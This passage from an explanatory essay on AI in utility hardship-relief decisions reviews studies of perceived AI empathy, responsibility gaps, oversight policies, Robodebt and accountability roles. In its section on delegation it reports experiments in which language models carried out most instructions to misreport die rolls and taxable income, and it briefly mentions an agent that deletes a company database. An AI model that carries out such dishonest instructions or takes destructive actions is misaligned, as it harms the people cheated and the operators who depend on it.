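| Caring | Wanting the person's life to go better | Useful, because a reviewer who cares is more likely to make an extra phone call |
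| Expressing | Showing any of these in words or tone | Helps people to speak openly, but doesn't change the result by itself |

Psychologists often call the first three cognitive, affective and motivational empathy. A person can have one without the others. For example, a skilled fraudster understands his victims but doesn't care about them, and a kind reviewer may misunderstand an applicant despite caring about her. A company can also send a letter that expresses all three even if nobody there has read the application.

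Understanding includes knowing the circumstances behind a record. The Institute for Employment Studies' *AI and inclusion* (2026) discusses a lawsuit in which employees allege that Meta used AI-powered systems to choose people for large-scale layoffs. They say that the selection disproportionately affected workers on maternity, parental or disability-related leave, and that the company did without the "considered judgment of managers who knew the work". Meta disputes the allegations and says that people made the decisions. Whatever the court decides, such systems could misjudge people who are on leave. Monitoring software records no activity for someone on maternity leave, and a manager who knows the reason will interpret that differently.

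### How people rate AI's replies

The part of empathy that AI does well is expressing it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in total. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4, and rated the compassion in each reply from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, the human replies came from five trained volunteers at crisis helplines in Toronto. The 247 participants gave the AI's replies 4.08 on average and the volunteers' replies 3.47. The AI's lead was 0.83 points among participants who didn't know which replies were the AI's, and 0.38 among those who did.

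The participants were judging replies to somebody else's troubles, and the volunteers, who normally support people by phone, had only one written message to show their skill. But the result is typical. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews that reached the same conclusion. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) found evidence in favour of AI in 13 of 15 studies of patient care. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) found it in all 19 comparisons, with an average lead of about half a standard deviation (g = 0.54).

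AI replies can also seem more useful. In *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026), 431 people read an example of online harassment, such as "You're an idiot", followed by advice to the target from GPT-4o, a layperson and a mental health professional. The largest gap was in how far the advice encouraged the target to act. GPT-4o averaged 5.22 and the professionals 3.61. However, the professionals knew nothing about the target beyond the abusive message, so they had little chance to use their training.

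Gueorguieva and colleagues studied what these well-liked replies contain. They compared 303 AI replies to support-seeking posts on Reddit with 290 replies by people with a background in psychology, and marked each phrase that served a purpose such as giving advice or validating a feeling. Most of the AI replies restated what the person had written, called the feelings understandable, and then alternated advice and information with more reassurance. This pattern fitted 83–90% of the AI replies, depending on the model, and 40% of the human ones. It also fitted most replies from three newer models.

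Only about 1% to 11% of the AI replies contained a question, depending on the model. A deployer could probably raise this share by instructing the model to ask questions, but the finding shows that a reply can be rated highly for empathy without asking anything. Restating what people have written can make them feel understood, but a hardship reviewer needs to learn what they have left out.

### The effect of knowing who replied

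People value the same words more when they believe a person wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received a reply. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. In the first study, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a different model and 272 people and found a difference of d = 0.47.

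According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, whether participants thought a person or an AI had written a reply mattered mainly when the reply stressed shared feeling or concern. They rated replies that showed only understanding almost the same either way. This suggests that people will accept "you have two payslips missing and the deadline is Friday" from a machine more readily than "we care about you".

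Not every experiment finds this penalty. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants preferred relationship advice written by AI even when the researchers attributed it to the wrong source. However, 288 participants (31%) failed a check on whether they remembered their task, so many may not have noticed the attribution.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them. Across four studies, people chose a human 57–62% of the time, although they rated the AI replies they received more highly. In the most realistic study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, knowing they would receive real replies to some of them. They chose a human 58% of the time, and about a quarter chose AI for most of their situations.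 AI replies were rated about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when undergraduates wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 points higher in another study, where the human replies came from crisis responders and other people selected for their skill. Part of AI's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with people who aren't especially good at expressing empathy.

The study closest to the hardship team's work is *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026). The researchers asked 3,514 people, mostly in Europe, to read the script of a phone call about an unpaid invoice, with either a human or an AI assistant. The table gives the estimated share of readers who would agree with each description.

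| Reader's view of the call | Human assistant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | 87% |
| Empathic | 79% | 75% |
| Efficient | 89% | 91% |
| Made the reader feel stigmatised | 19% | 11% |

The human assistant's lead in empathy was small, and the largest difference favoured the AI. Debt is embarrassing, and people may feel less judged by software. Two of the three researchers work for a debt collection company, which has an interest in this result. The human call also included a longer wait and more pauses, so the assistant wasn't the only difference between the scripts. Both calls ended with an agreed payment plan, so the study can't show how people feel when either kind of assistant turns them down.

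People who design relief schemes may misjudge what applicants want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in welfare decisions. According to the German science news service idw, people who received benefits were more sceptical of AI than people who didn't, and non-recipients systematically overestimated recipients' trust in it. König and Weissmueller (2025), in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 German civil servants to make 3,000 choices about handing empathic contact with clients to AI. How well the AI would serve clients influenced them more than how much work it would save, but good intentions won't protect clients if civil servants are wrong about what serves them.

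The simplest approach for the utility is to let each household choose whether to explain its situation to a person or to an AI assistant, and to make clear which is which. The company should also be careful about AI-drafted letters sent under a reviewer's name. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who suspected that AI had helped a human writer found the reply less empathic.

### Whether somebody has to care

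Some psychologists think AI replies lack what makes empathy valuable. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, argues that human empathy takes effort, and that this effort shows the recipient that they matter to somebody, as when a friend gives up an hour to listen. On this view, an AI's sympathetic words are an imitation, and perhaps a deceptive one, because the AI gives up nothing by replying and has no feelings to share or wish to help.

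*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposing view, focusing on whether AI's expressions of empathy help the recipient rather than whether AI can really empathise. Human empathy is scarce. People get tired of giving it and tend to avoid giving it to strangers, whereas an AI replies at any hour with the same patience. People also disclose personal information more readily to a virtual agent because they worry less about being judged. The paper nevertheless calls it dishonest and manipulative to use empathic AI without telling people what it is.

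Wenger and colleagues' results partly support both sides. People felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort, as Perry would expect. But they thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones, so they may be responding to signs of effort in the text, whether or not anyone made that effort.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude to its source. A parent's empathy is valuable to a child even if the child doubts that it is genuine. By the same reasoning, satisfaction scores are an unreliable measure of that value, because a customer can overvalue a kind message that does nothing for her.

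Somebody lying awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a bill may mostly need comfort, and in that case the recipient-centred view seems right. An applicant for relief needs more than comfort. When a reviewer sounds concerned, the applicant reasonably expects her to do something, such as check the figures again or speak to her manager. An AI's concern gives the applicant no reason to expect this unless the company has arranged for the conversation to lead to some action. Sympathy from a call centre employee who has no power to change anything gives no reason either.

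### The case against empathy as a guide

The psychologist Paul Bloom, a co-author of *In praise of empathic AI*, is better known for arguing against empathy. In *Against Empathy*, first an essay and then a book, he objects mainly to using shared feeling as a guide to what is right. He compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. It makes us favour people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us, and care more about one named child than about a thousand children in a table of statistics. Bloom would rather people act on compassion, meaning concern for others without feeling their pain, and reason carefully about the consequences.

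Inzlicht and colleagues cite research that supports parts of this argument. People often empathise more readily with members of their own ethnic, racial or religious group, and they will break norms of fairness to benefit somebody they empathise with. In a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues, participants who had imagined a gravely ill child's feelings were more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim.

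The hardship team could easily do the same. Suppose the budget covers 5,000 grants this month and two households are competing for the last one. One applicant phones in tears and describes her children doing their homework in coats. The other has a lower income and a colder house, but speaks little English and has only filled in the form. A reviewer who gives the grant to the first applicant will feel that she has been kind, but she will also have denied it to the second, whom she never had to speak to.

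Defenders of empathy can answer that its narrowness is partly a choice. Wenger and colleagues build on research that treats empathy as a choice people make after weighing its benefits and drawbacks. If so, an organisation can make empathy easier. A reviewer with 80 files to finish has good reason not to wonder about the person behind a badly completed form, and reducing the load to 30 would weaken that reason.

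A second answer is that rules also miss cases. Somebody had to imagine a woman leaving a violent partner before the utility could write an exception to its rule on new accounts. Bloom's objection is much stronger against using feelings to rank people than against using them to notice what a rule has missed.

Handing the ranking to an AI wouldn't guarantee fairness, because an AI can express equal empathy for everyone and still favour some people when it has to choose. In informal tests, Inzlicht and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed empathy equally for different groups and cited fairness as a reason not to favour anyone. But the language models that AlDahoul and colleagues tested strongly preferred requesters from some countries over others when they had to choose between two people.

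A sensible compromise is to let empathy influence what reviewers ask and how they speak, but have them use the company's written values to decide who gets relief. A reviewer who makes an exception should be able to name the fact that justifies it, and that fact should equally justify an exception for an applicant she found irritating.

### Letting the conversation change the decision

It is best to ask a household about its circumstances before refusing it, because half of the 600 households that the utility's AI would wrongly refuse each month never object afterwards. By phoning first, the company can hear from people who would not have contacted it themselves.

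The team has just enough time for this. Under the mixed rule for choosing cases, it can make about 1,300 calls a month, and about that many households have a borderline or high-stakes refusal. Up to 360 of the 600 wrongly refused households would then speak to a person first. Reviewers can skip the call when the documents already justify a grant, which leaves a little time for disputed cases, but a cold January would still require extra staff.

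Reviewers also need some discretion to depart from the rules, because callers will mention things nobody foresaw. But unlimited discretion would bring back the problem Bloom describes. The company could let a reviewer grant temporary relief for an unforeseen reason, provided she records the reason and the head of customer support decides within a month whether it should apply to everybody.

When the answer is still no, the household needs reasons that it can check. Compare these two refusals:

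- "We understand how difficult this winter must be for you and your family, and we truly wish we could do more. Unfortunately, you do not qualify at this time."
- "We refused your application because your take-home pay averaged £1,940 from September to November. The limit for two people is £1,650. If either figure is wrong, or more people live with you, call us by 12 January. We will not chase your debt before then."

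The first letter is warmer, and an AI could produce thousands like it in slightly different words. The second helps the household more because it names the facts that could change the answer. A company can add a kind sentence to the second letter as long as it keeps the reasons.

Warm wording can do harm if it makes people less likely to object. Reviewers correct 120 of the 300 wrong refusals that households dispute each month. If a gentler letter persuaded a third of those households to accept the refusal, only 200 would object and reviewers would correct 80. Forty more households would go without help they were entitled to, while the company would receive fewer complaints and perhaps better satisfaction scores.

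An appeal should go to somebody who didn't make the first decision, can look at new evidence, and can change the result without asking permission. The legal right to human intervention is worth little if that person can only repeat the refusal. If the company doesn't intend to change a decision, perhaps because the budget has run out, it should say so and tell the household where else to apply. Inviting people to share their story in that case would waste their time and raise false hopes.

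### One phone call

Suppose a woman applies for herself and her husband, who uses an oxygen concentrator at home. Her pay averages £1,940 a month, and the income limit for two people is £1,650. The AI estimates a 5% chance that the household qualifies and recommends refusal. The reviewer reads every document, also chooses "refuse", and rates her confidence as 5 out of 5. Her decision is right on the facts in the file. But the medical equipment makes this a high-stakes refusal, so the reviewer has to phone the applicant before refusing.

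The reviewer explains that she hasn't made a final decision and reads out the figures she is using. Then she asks, "Who is living with you at the moment?" The woman hesitates, and the reviewer waits. The woman says her two grandchildren have been living with her since October, while their mother is in hospital. She left them off the form because the instruction was to list people "named on the account or tenancy", and because she was afraid somebody might take the children away.

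The limit for four people is £2,300, so the household qualifies with £360 to spare, without any exception or generosity. The reviewer corrects the household size, asks for a letter from the children's school, and pauses debt collection until it arrives, as the company's rule on missing documents requires.

Understanding mattered most here, because the reviewer recognised that the hesitation meant something. The reviewer's tone probably made it easier for the woman to answer. Whether the reviewer shared her fear made no difference to the result, and a gruff applicant who had answered "the grandkids" would have received the same relief. An AI assistant could have asked the same question, and some people would find it easier to answer a machine, but asking would have helped only if the company had allowed the answer to reopen the case.

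Now suppose there are no grandchildren, but the woman is repaying £350 a month for her mother's funeral. That leaves her with £1,590, which is below the limit for two people, but the rule counts only income, so this time the reviewer does need discretion. She grants three months' relief and records the reason as "funeral debt brings usable income below the limit". The head of customer support then has to decide whether funeral debt should count for everyone. If so, the company adds a question about it to the form, so that the next applicant can get the same treatment without having to mention a death to a sympathetic reviewer.

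The unlisted grandchildren also reveal a fault in the form, because other applicants have probably understood the question about household members in the same way. The company can reword the question. It can't search its files for children nobody listed, but it can search for refused households whose income would be within the limit if one or two more people lived there, and phone those next.

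## Keeping people accountable for outcomes

If those phone calls turn up families the utility wrongly refused, somebody has to tell them, pay them what they missed and explain how it happened. "Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and each may have a different answer.

### Cause, blame, liability and repair

Suppose the AI treats a shift worker's one good month as normal income and recommends refusing their application, and a reviewer approves the refusal. The reviewer helped to cause this, as did the developer who set the software to read only the latest payslip and the manager who gave the reviewer four minutes for the file.

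On most philosophical accounts, people who cause harm deserve blame only if they could have known what was wrong and could have acted differently. The reviewer had little chance to do either. A manager who had heard about the payslip fault in October and done nothing would deserve much more blame.

A court can hold a party legally liable, and make it pay compensation or face a penalty, even if the party did nothing blameworthy. For example, an employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work.

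The duty to answer and repair is broader still, because the company owes the family an explanation and the missing relief even if everyone was careful and no court would hear the case. A lack of blame wouldn't justify leaving the household without heating. Disciplining the reviewer wouldn't help the household or the next shift worker.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour when they can predict and control it. The maker of a conventional machine knows the rules it follows, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over responsibility from the maker. But a machine that changes its own rules through experience may do things that neither the maker nor the operator could foresee. Blaming either would then be unfair, so Matthias thought society must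 either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

One reply is that people control the decision to use an unpredictable machine. Medsker and Virmani (2026) make this argument about AI agents in *The accountability vacuum*. When a system "decides" to delete a company's database, people have trained it, deployed it and given it permission to delete things. Medsker and Virmani think the word "autonomous" hides these choices, because engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step prompting, while philosophers use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles.

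This reply works well for harms that a deployer could have expected in general. The utility can't predict which households its AI will wrongly refuse, but it knows there will be about 600 a month. The reply is less convincing for a kind of failure that nobody had seen and no reasonable test would have found. In that case, it is fair to blame the company for taking a risk only to the extent that the risk was unreasonable.

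A second reply is that the gap concerns blame, and the other kinds of responsibility can be assigned in advance. For example, a company can promise to compensate every household it wrongly refuses, whoever was at fault. An organisation that doesn't decide beforehand who is responsible will find it much harder to decide afterwards, so the gap is partly a choice. Medsker and Virmani still see a practical problem in what they call distributed causation, where no single person controlled everything that led to the outcome, though large organisations had this problem long before AI.

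### The moral crumple zone

People can also be blamed for outcomes over which they had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on confusing instruments and automation.

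Operators are sometimes at fault, though. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, describes a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode that killed a motorcyclist in April 2024. The driver, who was supposed to supervise the car, admitted to looking at his phone, and police arrested him on charges of vehicular homicide. Elish's idea doesn't excuse him, but it is a reason to also ask whether the company had designed a job that people can't do reliably, such as watching a car that almost always drives itself.

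Courts can divide blame between the user of an automated system and its maker. In August 2025 a Florida jury considered a 2019 crash that killed a woman after a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a dropped phone. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

Elish's argument rests on a few detailed cases, so it can't show how often operators take unfair blame. But it suggests asking, after a wrong refusal, what the hardship reviewer could see, how long she had, and what would have happened if she had rejected the AI's recommendation.

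### Tracking reasons and tracing people

Prompted largely by debates about weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for people to be in control of an autonomous system. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The second, tracing, requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that they are responsible for it.

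Neither condition requires someone to approve each decision. A hardship system could satisfy tracking without anyone watching it if it grants relief when households are cold and poor and stops when they aren't. A system that responds mainly to unpaid bills could fail tracking even if someone reviews every file.

Critics ask whose reasons the system should track. The finance director wants to save money, the charity wants nobody to go cold, and a system can't fully follow both. The utility's record of values partly answers this objection by fixing which reasons count. The conditions are also hard to measure. An organisation could appear to satisfy tracing by sending a manager on a course and putting her name on a form. Preventing this requires a stricter version of tracing, in which the person who understands the system also has the power to change or stop it.

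### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, on the available evidence, people can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives false reassurance, so governments adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who was supposed to catch the error.

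Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

The first flaw doesn't appear in every case. The law students who reviewed debt cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and reviewers do better when they can find information that the AI lacks. But Green's demand for evidence still holds, because a deployer can't tell whether its own reviewers will catch mistakes as well as those students did until it tests them.

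There is still a case for keeping a human decision-maker. Green accepts that some decisions need discretion. A person who sees individual cases can also notice something that nobody thought to measure, and can refuse to take part. Bonderud quotes another argument from a 1979 IBM training manual: "a computer can never be held accountable", and so must never make a management decision. The premise is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Somebody has to answer for the decision, but that could be the executive who approved the system rather than a person who clicks on each file.

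### How delegation makes cheating easier

The ability to refuse matters because people behave less honestly when they can hand a task to a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Participants earned the reported number in cents for each roll, so honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average and ten reported sixes would earn 60.

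In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
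| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People have to spell out the lie when they write "if the roll is 2, report 6", but not when they turn a dial towards profit. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among the roughly half who did were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for AI models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. But the AI models carried out more of the instructions to cheat fully. In this game and a second one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of them, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% in the die game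 and 60% in the tax game.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness worked less well. This is a problem because a provider can't foresee and ban every form of cheating. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, and the participants kept the money, whereas a manager who cuts relief usually benefits less directly.

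The finding about the dial seems the most useful for an organisation. The instruction "Reduce relief spending by 10% while remaining accurate" is much closer to a dial than to a rule. If the utility's managers want the AI to refuse more people, they should have to write down the rule for doing so, such as "count only the applicant's best month", with a name beside it. Some would probably decide against the rule once they saw it in writing.

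### Robodebt: who designed, approved, questioned and defended it

People in the Australian government knew what was wrong with the Robodebt scheme at almost every stage. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes published its report in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog post, reproduces much of the report's overview.

Officials at the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran benefit payments, designed the scheme in late 2014. When someone's reported income didn't match their tax records and they didn't explain the difference, the system spread their employer's yearly figure evenly over the period and treated any excess as undeclared income.

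Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost his job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, his pay comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count that A$1,000 as unreported income in each fortnight he was on benefits, and he would be asked to pay money back. The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so averaging could create a debt for someone who had reported their income correctly.

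Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, lists many of the people who objected before the scheme started. Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts. In November 2014 David Mason, at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, called the proposal flawed because averaging didn't comply with the law. In-house lawyers at DSS raised the same concern.

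The government still approved the plan quickly. In February 2015, DHS told ministers in writing that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed that the departments should develop it. By 3 March, the draft for the Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no new law was necessary. The Cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

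Staff ran a pilot and a manual version in 2015. The online system was fully in use from September 2016 and soon sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Newspapers ran many stories about wrong debts, and about one young man's suicide.

The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at this point, but ministers and officials defended it. DSS obtained new internal legal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated and pressed for the earlier advice. Officials provided that advice but falsely said that DHS had since changed the process. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited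 that report against critics.

The government continued to defend the scheme in public and in private. According to the Goulburn Post, the commission found that Stuart Robert, a later minister, had cited statistics about the accuracy of debts "which he knew could not be right". Robert replied that he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme. In August 2018, outside solicitors had given DSS draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but nobody there had it finalised or acted on it. It took two court cases and an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, to end averaging in November 2019. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

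Consequences for individuals took much longer and were limited. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the royal commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had corruptly misled DSS officials as they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary who had raised concerns about averaging in January 2015, had corruptly misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and the former head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) quotes Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 and called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

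Liability, as opposed to blame, fell mainly on the state. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022. Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* includes the headings "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence".

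### Whether a person in each case would have prevented it

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." The process used before Robodebt largely supports this view. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person concerned and, if necessary, requiring the employer to supply detailed pay records. That process relied on real evidence, and it was too slow to do harm on Robodebt's scale. The scheme's first phase covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years to examine at the old rate.

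But employees processed cases in the 2015 manual version, which also used the tax office figures to raise debts when nobody replied. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts this phase as part of the scheme. The requirement to find out what people had earned had protected them earlier. Once management dropped that requirement, an employee could process the case and still produce an unlawful debt.

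Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the problem in her own files. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and a help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later she wrote to Campbell. She had the competence, information and courage to object, but she had no power to stop the scheme.

The tribunal that heard appeals had more power, and its record is the best test of the claim. Its members set aside some debts because income averaging alone couldn't prove that someone owed money. DHS then recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal's decisions were unpublished, which made them easier to ignore. The scheme continued for years even though independent people had examined individual cases closely, decided them correctly and had their decisions enforced.

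Involving a human in each case would have prevented much of the harm only if that person had to check actual earnings. The most reliable safeguard would have been somebody with the power to stop income averaging altogether. Robodebt tracked the wish to save money very well, but it failed the stricter version of tracing because officials such as Mason and Taylor understood the scheme without controlling it, while the Cabinet committee could have rejected it but received a misleading account.

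Robodebt also complicates Green's proposal. The scheme had institutional approval from the Cabinet and, in effect, from the Ombudsman, but both relied on misleading information. Public review might have done better, since critics outside government recognised the problem within months of the full launch. Benefit recipients, rather than front-line staff, were the main crumple zone. They had even less control than the staff but bore most of the burden, and had to find payslips from up to five years before to prove that they owed nothing.

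### Whether "the AI did it" is a defence

An AI system generally isn't legally liable for outcomes. It can't own property or appear in court, so a claim has to be against a person or an organisation.

In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow that, and it refused the refund, arguing that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't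 bind other courts, but its reasoning is conventional.

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

It is harder to decide whether the deployer or the provider should be accountable. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday argued that the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she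 allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. These rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead, but a provider can no longer assume it is protected because an employer makes the final decision.

The European Union has no general liability law for AI. As Medsker and Virmani note, the proposed AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn. New product liability rules treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A household that fell ill in an unheated flat might conceivably have a claim, but one that only missed out on £200 would not.

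That leaves many cases in which nobody can sue. If the utility's relief is voluntary, a wrongly refused household may have no legal right to it unless the company discriminated or broke a promise. The organisation itself must then create a duty to answer for its decisions.

### Six roles

Bonderud quotes the consultant Guy Pearce, who warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". The remedy is to give each duty to one person, together with enough power to carry it out. At the utility, the roles might look like this:

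| Role | Powers | Records | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive owner (chief operating officer) | Approve, fund, pause or end the system | Reasons for using it; every warning received and the reply | Answers to the board; loses part of her bonus if she ignores a warning |
| Owner of the value judgements (head of customer support) | Set the outcome, cut-off, exceptions and routing | The values record, with objections | Explains the choices to applicants' panel; loses the role after repeated unexplained departures |
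| Provider | Change the model, with notice | Known faults, versions and test results | Pays to recheck cases after a late fix or a fault it concealed |
| Reviewer | Override a case; place a one-day hold on similar refusals | Her first judgement, reason, time spent and documents opened | Coaching for mistakes; discipline only for neglect or dishonesty |
| Appeals officer | Reverse and backdate a decision; require a search for similar cases | Each reversal and its cause | Answers to the board for delays and for patterns she fails to report |
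| Auditor | See every file and interview anyone; report directly to the board | Samples, findings and management's replies | Replaced if she misses or softens serious findings |

Several of these powers respond to Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, published business rules, a body to audit automated decisions, better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, and standards for recording important decisions. It also recommended extending the law to former agency heads, so that they remain accountable after they leave. A private company can't discipline somebody who has left, but it can delay part of an executive's bonus for two or three years.

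The appeals officer's most important power is to make the company look for everyone else with the same problem when an appeal succeeds. At DHS, a successful appeal helped only the person who made it. The officer also needs to see how the decision was reached. Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed Robodebt decisions inside the agency, told the royal commission that the way debts arose seemed "bizarre or magical".

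Consequences should match how much control each person has. If reviewers expect punishment for every error, they will hide mistakes and stop reporting faults. Senior people need stronger incentives because they can ignore a problem without meeting the household it affects. The roles also depend on people talking to each other. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that good oversight comes from relationships among reviewers, developers and the people affected, as well as from the reviewer's relationship with the software. A monthly meeting between two reviewers and the provider's engineers would be a cheap way to start.

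A table like this cannot correct a bad goal. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Carney thinks Australia's reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of failures like Robodebt. If the utility's board demands savings that the company can make only by refusing people who qualify, careful records will mainly help someone prove later that this happened.

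### One wrong refusal

In November the provider tells the company that the model overestimates income from irregular shifts, and promises a fix by 1 January. The head of customer support could send every application that includes such income to a reviewer. She decides that a warning on the screen is enough, and records that the team has no spare time.

January is cold, and 15,000 applications arrive instead of 10,000. Two of the six reviewers are ill. On 8 January the other four warn the chief operating officer that they have less than eight minutes for each case they must check, when a proper review takes ten. The fix hasn't arrived, and she neither hires help nor pauses refusals.

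On 14 January a reviewer opens a shift worker's file. The worker's December pay of £2,260 was above the £1,800 limit for his household, but his three-month average was below it. The AI recommends refusal based on December alone. The reviewer checks the December payslip, skips the other two payslips and the phone call, and approves the refusal.

The refusal letter includes the £2,260 figure, so he can see the mistake and objects. The appeals officer averages the three payslips, gets £1,700, and grants relief backdated to 14 January. She apologises, tells him what went wrong, and orders a search for other affected applications. The fault normally affects about 150 applications a month, but at January's higher volume it may have affected 225. The company checks them all and phones the households it refused, whether or not they complained.

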